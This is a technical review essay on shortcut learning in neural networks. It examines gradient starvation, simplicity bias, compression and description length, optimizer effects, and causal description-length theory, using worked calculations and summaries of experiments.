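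The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the color. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed color, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident about color, so the digit's shape outweighed the color when both were present. They compare this to an example from earlier work, a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm, but the network then has no incentive to learn chess, even though the games in the book contain what it needs.

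These results probably overstate the method's performance a little. For the colored digits, all the methods were tuned on the test environment, which a designer wouldn't normally have. For the celebrity photographs, the method needed a modified penalty with four tuned settings, and a method that uses information about the groups still did better, with 87.8% accuracy in the worst group.

Compression doesn't explain why spectral decoupling works as a remedy. Color correctly predicts about 85% of the training labels, so encoding them from color takes about 0.61 bits each, against 0.81 from shape. Spectral decoupling lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. A learner that minimized description length would have no reason to rely on shape instead of color. Pezeshki and colleagues also suggest that starving the other features protects a network from overfitting if the feature it learns first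 keeps working on new data.

### Simple things first

Starvation requires one feature to get ahead, and researchers have found several regular patterns in what networks learn first. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) gave the name *spectral bias* to networks' tendency to learn slow variations across the inputs before rapid ones. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for a network's early gains in accuracy, and that the network learned more complex functions later. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes similar work by Refinetti and colleagues, in which networks learned distributions of increasing complexity. Belrose and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to the statistics of the data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. For example, the average image of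 a class is a simpler statistic than the way its pixels vary together.

Recent theory describes learning as a series of steps. When the starting weights are small, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops sharply and then flattens again. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a model of two-layer networks, the network learns a new feature at each drop. The paper proves that its model matches gradient descent for one simple class of linear networks with starting weights close to zero. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has proved this stepwise pattern for all of training, especially in deeper networks.

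The simplest case has an exact solution, which Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out for a two-layer network without a nonlinear function, trained with squared error. If *s* is the strength of a direction in the data and σ is how much of it the network has learned, then

dσ/dt = 2σ(*s* − σ).

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to σ, and it is faster for stronger directions. Suppose two directions have strengths 1 and 0.25, and both start at σ = 0.001. By time 6, the network has learned 99% of the strong direction and about 7% of the weak one, which is half learned at about time 11.

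The network eventually learns the weak direction, because learning the strong one doesn't use up the weak one's signal. Learning features in order therefore delays some of them but doesn't by itself starve them. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses "gradient starvation" for something closer to a delay. In the transformers it studies, the loss curves much more sharply along the directions that carry syntax than along those that carry meaning, so syntax dominates each update. The signal for meaning is small from the start, even before the network has learned any syntax.

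*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied how complex a shortcut was and how closely it matched the label, and found that simpler or more accurate shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended feature. The networks formed separate parts for the two features, and they kept the shortcut even after fully learning the intended one. Qiu et al. say this explains why retraining the last layer works. The two phases of learning sometimes overlapped, which is a problem for methods that find the shortcut by looking at what a network learns early.

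### Learned first or simpler to represent

Networks tend to learn simple features first, so it is hard to know whether simplicity or timing makes those features dominant. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) separated the two by controlling the order of training. The network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was the parity rule described earlier, applied to four of the other inputs.

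The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one more slowly, and it ended with perfect accuracy on both. The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature.

They then trained other networks on the hard feature first, adding the easy one only after the networks had learned it. This narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap came from the measurement. A network can compute parity through several intermediate steps, and activity that represents those steps doesn't count as representing parity itself. When they counted every pattern of the relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature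 had a slight advantage. When they trained both features at once, the gap stayed large even with the broader count.

Learning order therefore explains a good part of the dominance, but only together with the many ways of representing a hard feature. The experiment doesn't measure starvation directly, because each feature had its own output and labels, so the network couldn't reach a low loss by learning only the easy feature, as it can when both features predict the same label. The experiment also measures how much of a layer's activity a feature accounts for, which may differ from how much the feature influences an answer. Lampinen and colleagues report that the architecture, optimizer and task can shift or even reverse these biases.

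### How strong a shortcut has to be

The proof in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that the misleading feature gets ahead depends on a condition that compares two strengths. If β_s is the strength of the shortcut, β_c that of the intended feature and α the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, the network learns the shortcut faster at the start when

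β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 comes from the exceptions. Before training, the network on average favors neither label, so each example pushes with an average strength of 0.5. All the examples push the intended feature in the same direction, but for the shortcut a share α pushes one way and 1 − α pushes the other, leaving a net factor of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1.

For the bird photographs α is 0.95, so the factor is 0.9, and the background is learned faster at first if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If the background matched in only 75% of the photographs, it would have to be more than twice as strong, and at 60% more than five times. When the condition holds, the loss on the exceptions rises at first while the loss on the other examples falls. In a ResNet50 trained on the bird photographs, the output for the backgrounds alone settled much faster than the output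 for the birds alone, as expected if the background is strong enough.

The theorem describes only an initial period of unspecified length. It assumes that the network is extremely wide and has separate parts for the two features, that strength is the same in every example, and that the intended feature always agrees with the label. Strength is an unknown quantity in the theorem, so nobody can check the figure of 1.11 against real photographs without first choosing a way to measure strength.

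### The same images with another optimizer

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves further along the strong directions of an update than along the weak ones. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language models, takes steps of about equal length along all directions. With a simplified version of Muon, the linear network described above learns all directions at the same rate, so it finishes the weak ones first. If the strengths are 1 and 0.25, it finishes the weak direction in half the time it needs for the strong one.

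Dragutinović and colleagues tested how this affects shortcuts. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so that the shape and the pixel each predicted every training label. They trained a small convolutional network on these pictures, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in another digit's position.

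At the standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied more on the shape, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When they varied the brightness, SGD was more accurate on digits without the pixel if the pixel was faint, and Muon was more accurate if it was bright. Their explanation is that SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the shape when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. Muon has an advantage with a bright pixel because it learns both features at once. They saw the same reversal when the pixel appeared in only 95% or 90% of the training images, this time measured on digits with a misplaced pixel.

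Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the optimizer made no difference, but they did not test Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite work in which Muon generalized better when 99% of the examples contained a dominant shortcut, which agrees with their own result for bright pixels.

The comparison used the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training. Finding that point requires test images without the shortcut pixel, so a designer who didn't know about the pixel couldn't stop training there. Throughout training, a simple classifier could recover both the shape and the pixel from the last hidden layer of either network. The networks had therefore learned both features, and the optimizers differed in how much weight the network's answer gave to each. That is a milder effect than failing to learn a feature at all.

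### Compression or a separate cause

Gradient starvation can look like compression because, for a confidently classified example, the loss nearly equals the size of its gradient with respect to the margin. At a margin of 5 both are about 0.0067, which for the loss is 0.0097 bits. The gradient for learning another feature therefore shrinks along with the number of bits that feature could still save. An ideal compressor also stops adding features when describing another one would take more bits than it saves. Starvation resembles compression even more closely when description length is measured by prequential coding, which gives a short description to whatever a network learns from few examples.

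A compressor adds up a rule's savings over all the examples and compares the total with the rule's length, which is why, in the earlier calculation, the bird rule became the shorter description after about 9,530 photographs. Gradient descent doesn't make this comparison. The condition β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c doesn't contain the number of examples, so gradient descent learns the same feature first whether there are a thousand photographs or a million.

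That difference is harder to observe at the end of training. If the share of exceptions stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, which makes them harder for a network of a given size to memorize. The exceptions then affect training for longer, and the network may eventually learn the bird. Marty and colleagues found that their networks switched features as the data grew, as optimal compressors would, but starvation with limited memorization could produce a switch in the same direction. Their main evidence for compression is therefore that the switches happened close to the dataset sizes they had calculated.

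The models that Puli and colleagues trained are harder to explain by compression. A rule based on the perfect feature has no exceptions, while the rule the models learned required memorizing the answer to every example on which the shortcut failed. Unless the perfect feature took many more bits to describe, the models learned the rule with the longer description. They did so because of the shortcut's scale and the preference for large margins.

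The bright-pixel experiments separate the two explanations most clearly. The rule "pixel here, digit 3" takes the same number of bits to describe whether the pixel is faint or bright and whether the optimizer is SGD or Muon, but changing either the brightness or the optimizer affected which feature the network relied on. Prequential code length could reflect both changes but, as before, wouldn't explain them. Starvation is therefore better understood as a separate cause. It often favors the same feature as compression would, because features that are strong in ordinary images, such as a large area of blue, also tend to have short descriptions.

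## Whether trained networks choose the shortest description

Step 3 of the argument is that trained networks favor short descriptions. Gradient starvation can make a network rely on a shortcut regardless of how long the shortcut's description is, so step 3 needs evidence about description length itself. Some of that evidence comes from untrained networks.

### Functions from random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, counted which functions a network computes most often when its weights are random. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. It took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answered 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of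 them.

They drew random weights up to ten billion times. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice. Instead, the *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1 / (88.7 × *r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most common function would therefore appear about once in 89 draws and the hundredth about once in 8,900. The formula also implies that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can show a range of only about ten orders of magnitude.

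The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of answers, much as zip programs do, so a list of 128 zeros scores very low and a random-looking list scores high. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

The theory behind the experiment gives an upper limit on the probability of a function *f*:

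P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a* × K(*f*) + *b*).

K(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. The limit means that a complex function can't be common, but a simple function can still be rare. Any bias must stay within this limit, but the theory doesn't prove that a network has one, so the evidence for the bias is experimental.

Training differs from drawing random weights, but Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that it picks more or less at random among all the weights that fit the training data. They checked this on the small network by comparing how often training found each function with how often random sampling would have found it. The frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. However, ordinary stochastic gradient descent never fitted the training data in this task, so they used two other training methods. They call the evidence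 promising and say the question needs much more work.

### How strong the bias has to be

Even if a network is much more likely to produce a particular simple function than a particular complex one, it can still usually produce a complex function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) argues that networks generalize because their bias toward simple functions almost exactly cancels this growth. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

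With a slightly weaker bias, where a function's probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8 K), the total probability at each complexity K instead grows as 2^(0.2 K). Functions of complexity 100 are then, taken together, about 65,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the bias in a network with ten layers of 40 units, using the same seven-input task. They chose tanh units, which apply an S-shaped function, because the spread of the random starting weights affects the bias with tanh but hardly does with ReLU. They varied the spread from 1 to 8. At 1, the network was nearly equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that the network mostly produced those.

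They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Fully connected networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs also did worse as the spread of the starting weights grew.

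The results can also be compared with the two-part code. Mingard and colleagues estimate the chance that training ends at a function by multiplying two numbers: the function's probability before training and its chance of fitting all *m* training examples. If the function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the second number is about (1 − ε)^*m*. Taking −log₂ of the product gives, apart from a constant,

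K(*f*) + *m* × log₂(1 / (1 − ε)).

Like the crossover formula, this estimate includes a fixed number of bits for the function and additional bits for each example. It matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, across several targets and training-set sizes.

The calculation also helps explain why the network with the stronger bias usually settled on a function simpler than the target. Suppose a function is wrong on six of the 128 inputs. It fits a random training set of 64 only if all six fall in the other half, which happens about 1.4% of the time, a penalty of about 6 bits. If the function is more than 6 bits simpler than the target, it is on average the more likely result. Such a function resembles a shortcut because it fits the training data and is simpler than the target, but is wrong on some other inputs.

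It isn't quite a shortcut, though, because the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. Neither study gave a network two features to choose between. Mingard and colleagues also claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all.

### Predicting when a network changes features

Marty and colleagues used description lengths to calculate how many examples a network would need before it switched from one feature to another, then trained networks to see when they switched. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and classified the colored digits described earlier.

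In their first scenario, the color gave the right label 75% of the time, the shape of the digit always did, and there were no watermarks. Using the shape instead of the color therefore saved about 0.81 bits per label. In the second, they flipped 15% of the labels, so the shape was right only 85% of the time. The two environments were equally common, which made the color useless by itself. But each image also had one of 50 watermarks specific to its environment, so a network could determine the label exactly from the watermark and the color together, even when the label had been flipped.

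Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule by prequential coding and also counted half-learned versions of it. In the earlier example of a learning curve, the finished network was 1,350 bits long and used 0.1 bits per label. If training stops after 1,000 examples, the network is only 350 bits long but uses 0.2 bits per label, which gives a shorter total description for up to 10,000 labels. For each dataset size, they picked the version of any rule with the shortest total, and they noted the size at which the shortest description switched from one feature to the other.

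They then trained new networks on the full images, which contained every feature. They shuffled one feature at a time among the test images, as Shah and colleagues did, and counted the network as having switched at the dataset size where shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

Across all the configurations tested, the calculated and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where the two sizes are equal, so the calculation gets the sizes roughly right as well as their order. The correlation alone would not show this, because it could be just as high if every calculated size were, say, three times too large.

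Marty and colleagues' paper contradicts itself about the effect of adding watermarks, which makes the watermark rule longer. The main text says that more watermarks should delay the switch from the digit to the watermark, but the plot's caption says that greater complexity makes the switch come earlier. The crossover formula supports the main text, since a longer watermark rule needs more examples before its better predictions make up for its length. A longer digit rule would make the switch come earlier, but the experiment varied the watermark rule. The caption is probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from its description of the other plot, where less predictive features do make the switch come earlier.

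The networks also switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. This is only weak evidence against compression, because the theory leaves out models that mix the two features.

A more serious limit is that the description lengths were calculated using the same kind of network whose choices were observed, so the result supports step 3 only when "short" means short for that kind of network. The experiment also covers only one artificial task and small, fully connected networks. Marty and colleagues say they kept it small because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

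### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether language models prefer short descriptions. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition the errors were random, and in another they were *coherent*, meaning that a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

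The idea behind the design was that random errors take a long description, because a model has to store each one, while a coherent false rule may be about as short as the true one. A compressor should then favor the correct solution over random errors but not over a coherent false rule. The first version of the preprint also claimed that this preference grows with the length of the false rule, but the current version withdraws the claim because the measure behind it was misleading.

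The earlier measure compared the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half equally among 12 errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution is more probable than any single error, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov now divides the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of the correct solution and every error the generator could have written. A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50%.

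For a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across four training runs. The old comparison gave 87.4% for the same models. Smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, scored below 50%, at least partly because they spread some of their probability over strings that never occurred in training. Against a coherent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the incorrect solutions were slightly shorter strings, and on problems where the lengths matched, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models therefore showed no preference for the correct rule over a coherent false one.

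An ideal compressor might not prefer the correct solution even when the errors are random. Correct solutions make up half the data, so the shortest code gives them half the probability. Each problem's error appears only once, so storing which of 12 equally likely errors it received takes about 3.6 bits and saves only 3.6 bits. A model can also score above 50% by giving probability to errors that never occur. If it gave incorrect solutions half its probability, but about 30% of that half went to strings the generator never produces, the correct solution would have 59% of the remaining probability. The score of 59.0% may therefore reflect a preference for what is easier to describe, or only an inaccurate model of the errors.

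### Longer false rules

Krestnikov also tested whether the length of a false rule matters. The rule gave the wrong answer to a multiplication by adding an offset from a fixed table to the correct product. The size of the first number determined which offset to use. With a four-entry table, for example, the rule used the remainder after dividing that number by 4. A longer table makes a longer rule, so if networks resisted long rules more strongly, the correct solution's share should have risen with the size of the table. The results for the model with 86 million parameters were:

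| Number of offsets in the table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution's share, against every possible error | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct solution's share, against the one error in the training data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |

Krestnikov gave up the claim because the first row doesn't rise. The second row rises because models that haven't learned the table spread their probability over several possible errors, so the correct solution looks stronger when compared with just one of them.

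The flat first row is weaker evidence against step 3 than it seems, because the crossover formula predicts that table length should hardly matter here. A problem has at most 18 possible errors, so stating an offset takes about 4.2 bits, and the offset saves up to 4.2 bits each time it predicts an error. If the roughly 1,340 scored problems were spread evenly, each entry of the longest table would apply to about 21 of them and save many times more bits than it takes to state. An ideal compressor would therefore learn all four tables and score about 50% each time.

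The second row is harder to reconcile with ideal compression. With 64 offsets, the models assigned the error in the training data only about 0.39 times the probability of the correct solution. A model that had learned the table of offsets would have assigned them equal probability. The models failed to learn a rule of fewer than 300 bits that would have shortened the description of their training data by much more. This shows that training can miss a short program, but it doesn't refute step 3 if "short" means short for the network, since a table may be hard for a transformer to learn.

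The claim that networks don't resist coherent falsehoods holds for most of the false rules in the study, but not for the single-offset rule. That rule is coherent, yet the correct solution's share was 55.6%, and it was above 50% for every model size. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

### False answers that a model can predict

In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors the same and changed how the training data picked one of them. Sometimes the choice was random. Sometimes it came from a ten-entry table, in which the last digit of one number in the problem determined the entry, so a model could learn to predict the error. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits, or the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. The results for a model with 474 million parameters, with 50% as the neutral score, were:

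| How the training data chose the error | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By one last digit | 43.4% |

The correct solution's share fell as the error became easier for a model to predict. The contrast between random errors and errors determined by one digit also held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. Even so, the correct solution had 65.1% of the probability in the one-digit case when Krestnikov compared it with only the error that the digit determined in the training data.

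This experiment fits the compression argument better than the table experiment does, because predictable errors also take fewer bits to store. But for the same reason, it can't show whether the models respond to predictability or to description length. A share below 50% might also mean that a model was less sure of the correct solution rather than that it favored the false one. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models' weights, so there is no way to tell which happened. Krestnikov therefore treats compression as a motivation for the study rather than something it measured.

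Shortcuts are regular enough to predict, the same property that made it hard for these models to avoid learning errors. For step 4, this means a network can learn a shortcut even if it isn't shorter to describe than the truth. In most of the cases here, the false rule only had to be learnable and as common as the true one.

### The noisy feature and an ideal compressor

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a noisy feature even though, as calculated earlier, a rule based on one of the more complex features was probably the shorter program. The complex rule would have saved 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples, so keeping the noisy feature would have given the shorter description only if the complex rule took more than 4,000 extra bits in the network's own code.

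Marty and colleagues' method could show whether a trained network chose the shortest description. This would require training networks on the complex features alone with increasing amounts of data and measuring the area above the learning curve.

The two experiments might have turned out differently even if both sets of networks compress in this sense, because the better rule saved different amounts per label. Changing from color to shape in their color scenario saved 0.81 bits per label, about eight times as much as in the noisy experiment. If the better rule took 2,000 extra bits in both cases, networks would switch at about 2,500 examples in the color scenario and at 20,000 in the noisy one. If it took 10,000 extra bits, the noisy case would need 100,000 examples, so networks that compress would keep the simple feature when trained on 40,000.

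If networks choose the shortest description in their own code, Shah and colleagues' networks should start to use the complex features once the training set is large enough. If they still ignored those features after training on millions of examples, step 3 would be doubtful even in its weaker sense.

### Networks with a different bias

If the preference for simple functions depends on design choices, it can't be a general law of learning. Teney and colleagues looked for designs that perform better without this preference. They optimized the function that each unit applies to its input, representing it as a chain of about 50 short straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured the complexity of the trained networks by how much the output rises and falls along straight paths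 between pairs of training examples.

For ordinary image classification, the procedure gained almost nothing. Starting from the ReLU, it arrived at a smooth curve very like the GeLU, which is already in common use. But when the same networks had to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity, instead of choosing a class, new activation functions clearly did better, and the networks that did best computed more complex functions. On 16 tables of ordinary data, such as records with dates and categories, the new activation functions removed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which often do better on such data. On modular addition, which starts again from zero after a fixed number, networks with the new activation functions learned about ten times faster.

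A bias toward simple functions helps when it matches the data. Mingard and colleagues found that a weaker bias hurt performance on simple targets, while Teney and colleagues found that a weaker bias helped on tasks where a small change in the input can abruptly change the answer. Their results also show that the strength of the bias depends on each unit's activation function and on the starting weights, and that designers can change it.

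Teney and colleagues also tried to change which feature a network uses. Their images joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, much like those of Shah and colleagues, but with ten classes. A network with ReLUs relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function chosen to favor the photograph, the network used the photograph more, but it still didn't match a network trained on photographs alone. With enough training, it went back to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler feature. Choosing the activation function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know which feature was the shortcut.

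### Are trained language models compressible?

Most of these experiments use small networks. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points in training. They asked whether a theoretical measure of a model's complexity agrees with how far the model can be compressed in practice.

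The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how precisely a trained network's weights must be specified to keep its loss almost the same. If many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss, λ is lower and the network takes fewer bits to describe. For a loss tolerance ε, the number of bits is roughly λ × log₂(1/ε). An ordinary model with two weights has λ = 1, so at a tolerance of one in a thousand it takes about 10 bits. If one of the weights has no effect on the output, λ is 0.5 and the model takes about 5 bits.

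In a two-part code suited to neural networks, a function has a shorter description if a larger volume of weights produces it. Such a function is also more likely to come up when weights are drawn at random, so the work on this code and the experiments with random weights describe the same preference in different terms.

To test the measure, Urdshals and colleagues rounded each weight of a Pythia model to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within a set limit. Models with a larger λ needed more values, and over much of training the relation was close to linear (R² = 0.98). They excluded some checkpoints from these fits and note that estimates of λ are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

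The result supports using compressibility as a measure of complexity in trained models, but it doesn't show that training chooses the shortest description. λ rose during training, so the models became harder to compress. This can happen with a compressor, because a longer model shortens the total description if its better predictions save more bits than its extra length adds. But a learner with no preference for short descriptions would also become harder to compress if it added detail as it trained. Showing that training chooses the shortest description would require comparing each model with others that fit the same data equally well, which Urdshals and colleagues did not do.

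### A tendency or a law

The evidence is against step 3 being a law. If it were, a code fixed in advance would be enough to predict which of two rules a network learns, whatever its design. But the spread of the starting weights, the activation function and, in the bright-pixel experiments, the optimizer can all change which rule a network learns, while the lengths of the two rules as programs stay the same. Networks also failed to learn a shorter program in the case of the 64-entry table and probably in that of the noisy feature.

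The evidence supports an approximate tendency for networks of common designs to choose the shortest description. It is strongest when length is measured in the network's own code. Using that measure, Marty and colleagues predicted the switching points well, though only on one small task. Step 4 is therefore a reasonable forecast when a shortcut is much easier for the network to learn than the intended rule and is almost never wrong in training. When the two rules are close in length, or when the shortcut has many exceptions in a large dataset, the choice may depend more on the design and the training method. If a network has learned a rule, that is some evidence that the rule was easy for it to learn, but little evidence that the rule is the shortest description of the data.

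## How varied data can make the intended rule the shorter description

Whether a network adopts an almost perfect shortcut depends on where its training data came from. A shortcut may be the shortest description of the labels in one collection of photographs but a poor one across many collections. The main reply to the compression argument is based on this difference. If each environment has its own shortcut, a description based on shortcuts must state each one, whereas the intended rule has to be stated only once.

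### Fifty archives with fifty shortcuts

Suppose the bird photographs come from several archives, and each archive has its own shortcut that never fails there. In one archive the water birds are always on water, in another they are always in the left half of the picture, and in a third they are always photographed at dusk. Suppose also that the bird rule makes no mistakes. If each shortcut takes 40 bits to state and the bird rule takes 2,000, the two descriptions are equally long at 50 archives, and the bird rule is shorter with 51 or more. Adding archives can therefore make the bird rule the shorter description even when every shortcut is perfect, but adding photographs from a single archive can't.

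This calculation leaves out the bits the receiver needs to identify each photograph's archive and choose among the fifty shortcuts. Naming the archive takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits per photograph, whereas the label takes only 1. The shortcuts therefore save bits only if the receiver already knows the archive or a model can recognize it from the image. If recognizing an archive takes 60 bits, each archive adds 100 bits in total, and the bird rule is shorter with 21 archives or more.

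When archives share shortcuts, more archives are needed to make the bird rule the shorter description. If fifty archives have only two shortcuts between them, the sender can state both in 80 bits and then use 1 bit per archive to say which applies, 130 bits in total. With two shortcuts, and assuming it takes no bits to recognize the archives, the bird rule would be shorter only with more than 1,920 archives. The variety of shortcuts therefore matters more than the number of sources.

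The contents of each archive matter too. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines robot controllers trained on several combined sub-datasets and proves that too little diversity within the sub-datasets and too much disparity between them both lead to shortcut learning. Counting bits gives a similar result for the birds. If an archive contains only water birds, a model that has recognized the archive needs just one more bit to label every bird in it, and archives that look very different are easy to recognize. If each archive takes 10 bits to recognize and 1 to label, the shortcuts remain shorter than the intended rule for up to 181 archives.

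### Archives that a model can't tell apart

If a model can't recognize the archive, it has to use the same shortcut for all of them, and a few unusual archives can then make a large difference. Suppose there are ten archives of equal size. In most of them the background gives the right label 95% of the time, but in some the link is reversed and the background is right only 5% of the time. The bird rule is right 99% of the time everywhere. The crossover formula then gives:

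| Reversed archives out of ten | Background's overall accuracy | Photographs needed to favor the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 9,530 |
| 1 | 86% | 3,890 |
| 2 | 77% | 2,810 |
| 3 | 68% | 2,380 |

A single reversed archive more than halves the number of photographs needed. Marty and colleagues likewise expect more diverse training environments to reduce the data a learner needs before it abandons the shortcut.

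A network may still use the background somewhat after the crossover. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier with one stable signal and one shortcut whose correlation with the label differs between families of data. If that correlation is positive on average across the training families, training pulls the classifier toward giving the shortcut a positive weight. This alone doesn't make the classifier fail on a new family, because the stable signal can still outweigh the shortcut. The background's average correlation with the label is positive in every row of the table, so a network might keep using it a little without making many more mistakes.

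### Why a causal description should be short

The bird rule can stay the same while the shortcuts vary because separate processes produce the rule and the shortcuts. For example, a duck's anatomy doesn't depend on where a photographer stands. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, developed a general theory that connects this kind of independence to description length.

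Their *algorithmic Markov condition* applies to individual objects, such as texts. Given the shortest descriptions of an object's direct causes, other objects that it doesn't affect don't shorten its description further. If two texts share long passages, for example, they must be causally connected, perhaps because one writer copied from the other or both copied from a third text.

The condition can't determine which of two objects is the cause, because describing the first object and then the second given the first takes about as many bits as describing them in the opposite order (*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, 2021). Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a postulate about mechanisms. If a source produces values of a cause X and a machine turns each value into an effect Y, the design of the source should reveal nothing about the design of the machine unless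 something else connects the two. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) likewise defines two mechanisms as independent if knowing the shortest description of one doesn't help to shorten the description of the other.

The shortest description of how X and Y behave together should then be a description of the source followed by a description of the machine. For any number of variables, and up to a constant, the postulate is

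K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = the sum over *j* of K(P(Xⱼ | the direct causes of Xⱼ)).

Each term on the right is the length of one mechanism's description. Janzing and Schölkopf reject a causal hypothesis if the descriptions of its mechanisms have a total length greater than that of the shortest joint description.

In one example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve with spread σ, centered on μ − λ when X is −1 and on μ + λ when X is 1. Describing X and then Y given X requires the numbers μ, λ and σ, which take 60 bits at 20 bits each. The reverse description starts with the distribution of Y, which has two humps and requires the same three numbers. It then gives the rule for guessing X from Y, an S-shaped curve that depends on μ and λ/σ². The reverse description takes 100 bits in total, 40 of which repeat information from its first part. This repetition shows that the reverse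 direction is wrong, even though both descriptions give the same probabilities.

They also prove that the reverse description of two variables can be at most about twice as long as the causal one. It reaches this limit if, for example, the source has one of 16 possible designs and the machine has one of another 16. The causal description states the two designs in 4 + 4 = 8 bits. In the reverse description, the distribution of Y and the rule for guessing X from Y can each depend on both designs. Each then has 256 possibilities and takes 8 bits to state, for a total of 16 bits.

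### Assumptions and counterexamples

The postulate assumes that the variables include every common cause, that no effect influences its own cause, and that the selection of the data doesn't create links between the variables. If no causal hypothesis satisfies the postulate, Janzing and Schölkopf suspect that one of these assumptions is false. Selection is a likely problem for photographs, because people choose which birds to photograph and which pictures to keep.

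The independence of mechanisms is a postulate, and it can fail. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) gives an example in which X follows a bell curve with spread σ and Y equals X plus noise with the same spread. A joint description states σ only once, so it is shorter than separate descriptions of the two mechanisms. The postulate therefore rules out X causing Y, even when X does cause Y. The two spreads could match if the same kind of instrument produced both sources of variation.

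Description length also depends on how precisely the probabilities are stated. If no program can compute a coin's probability of landing heads, that probability has infinite Kolmogorov complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest stating probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, which makes comparisons of description length depend on that choice.

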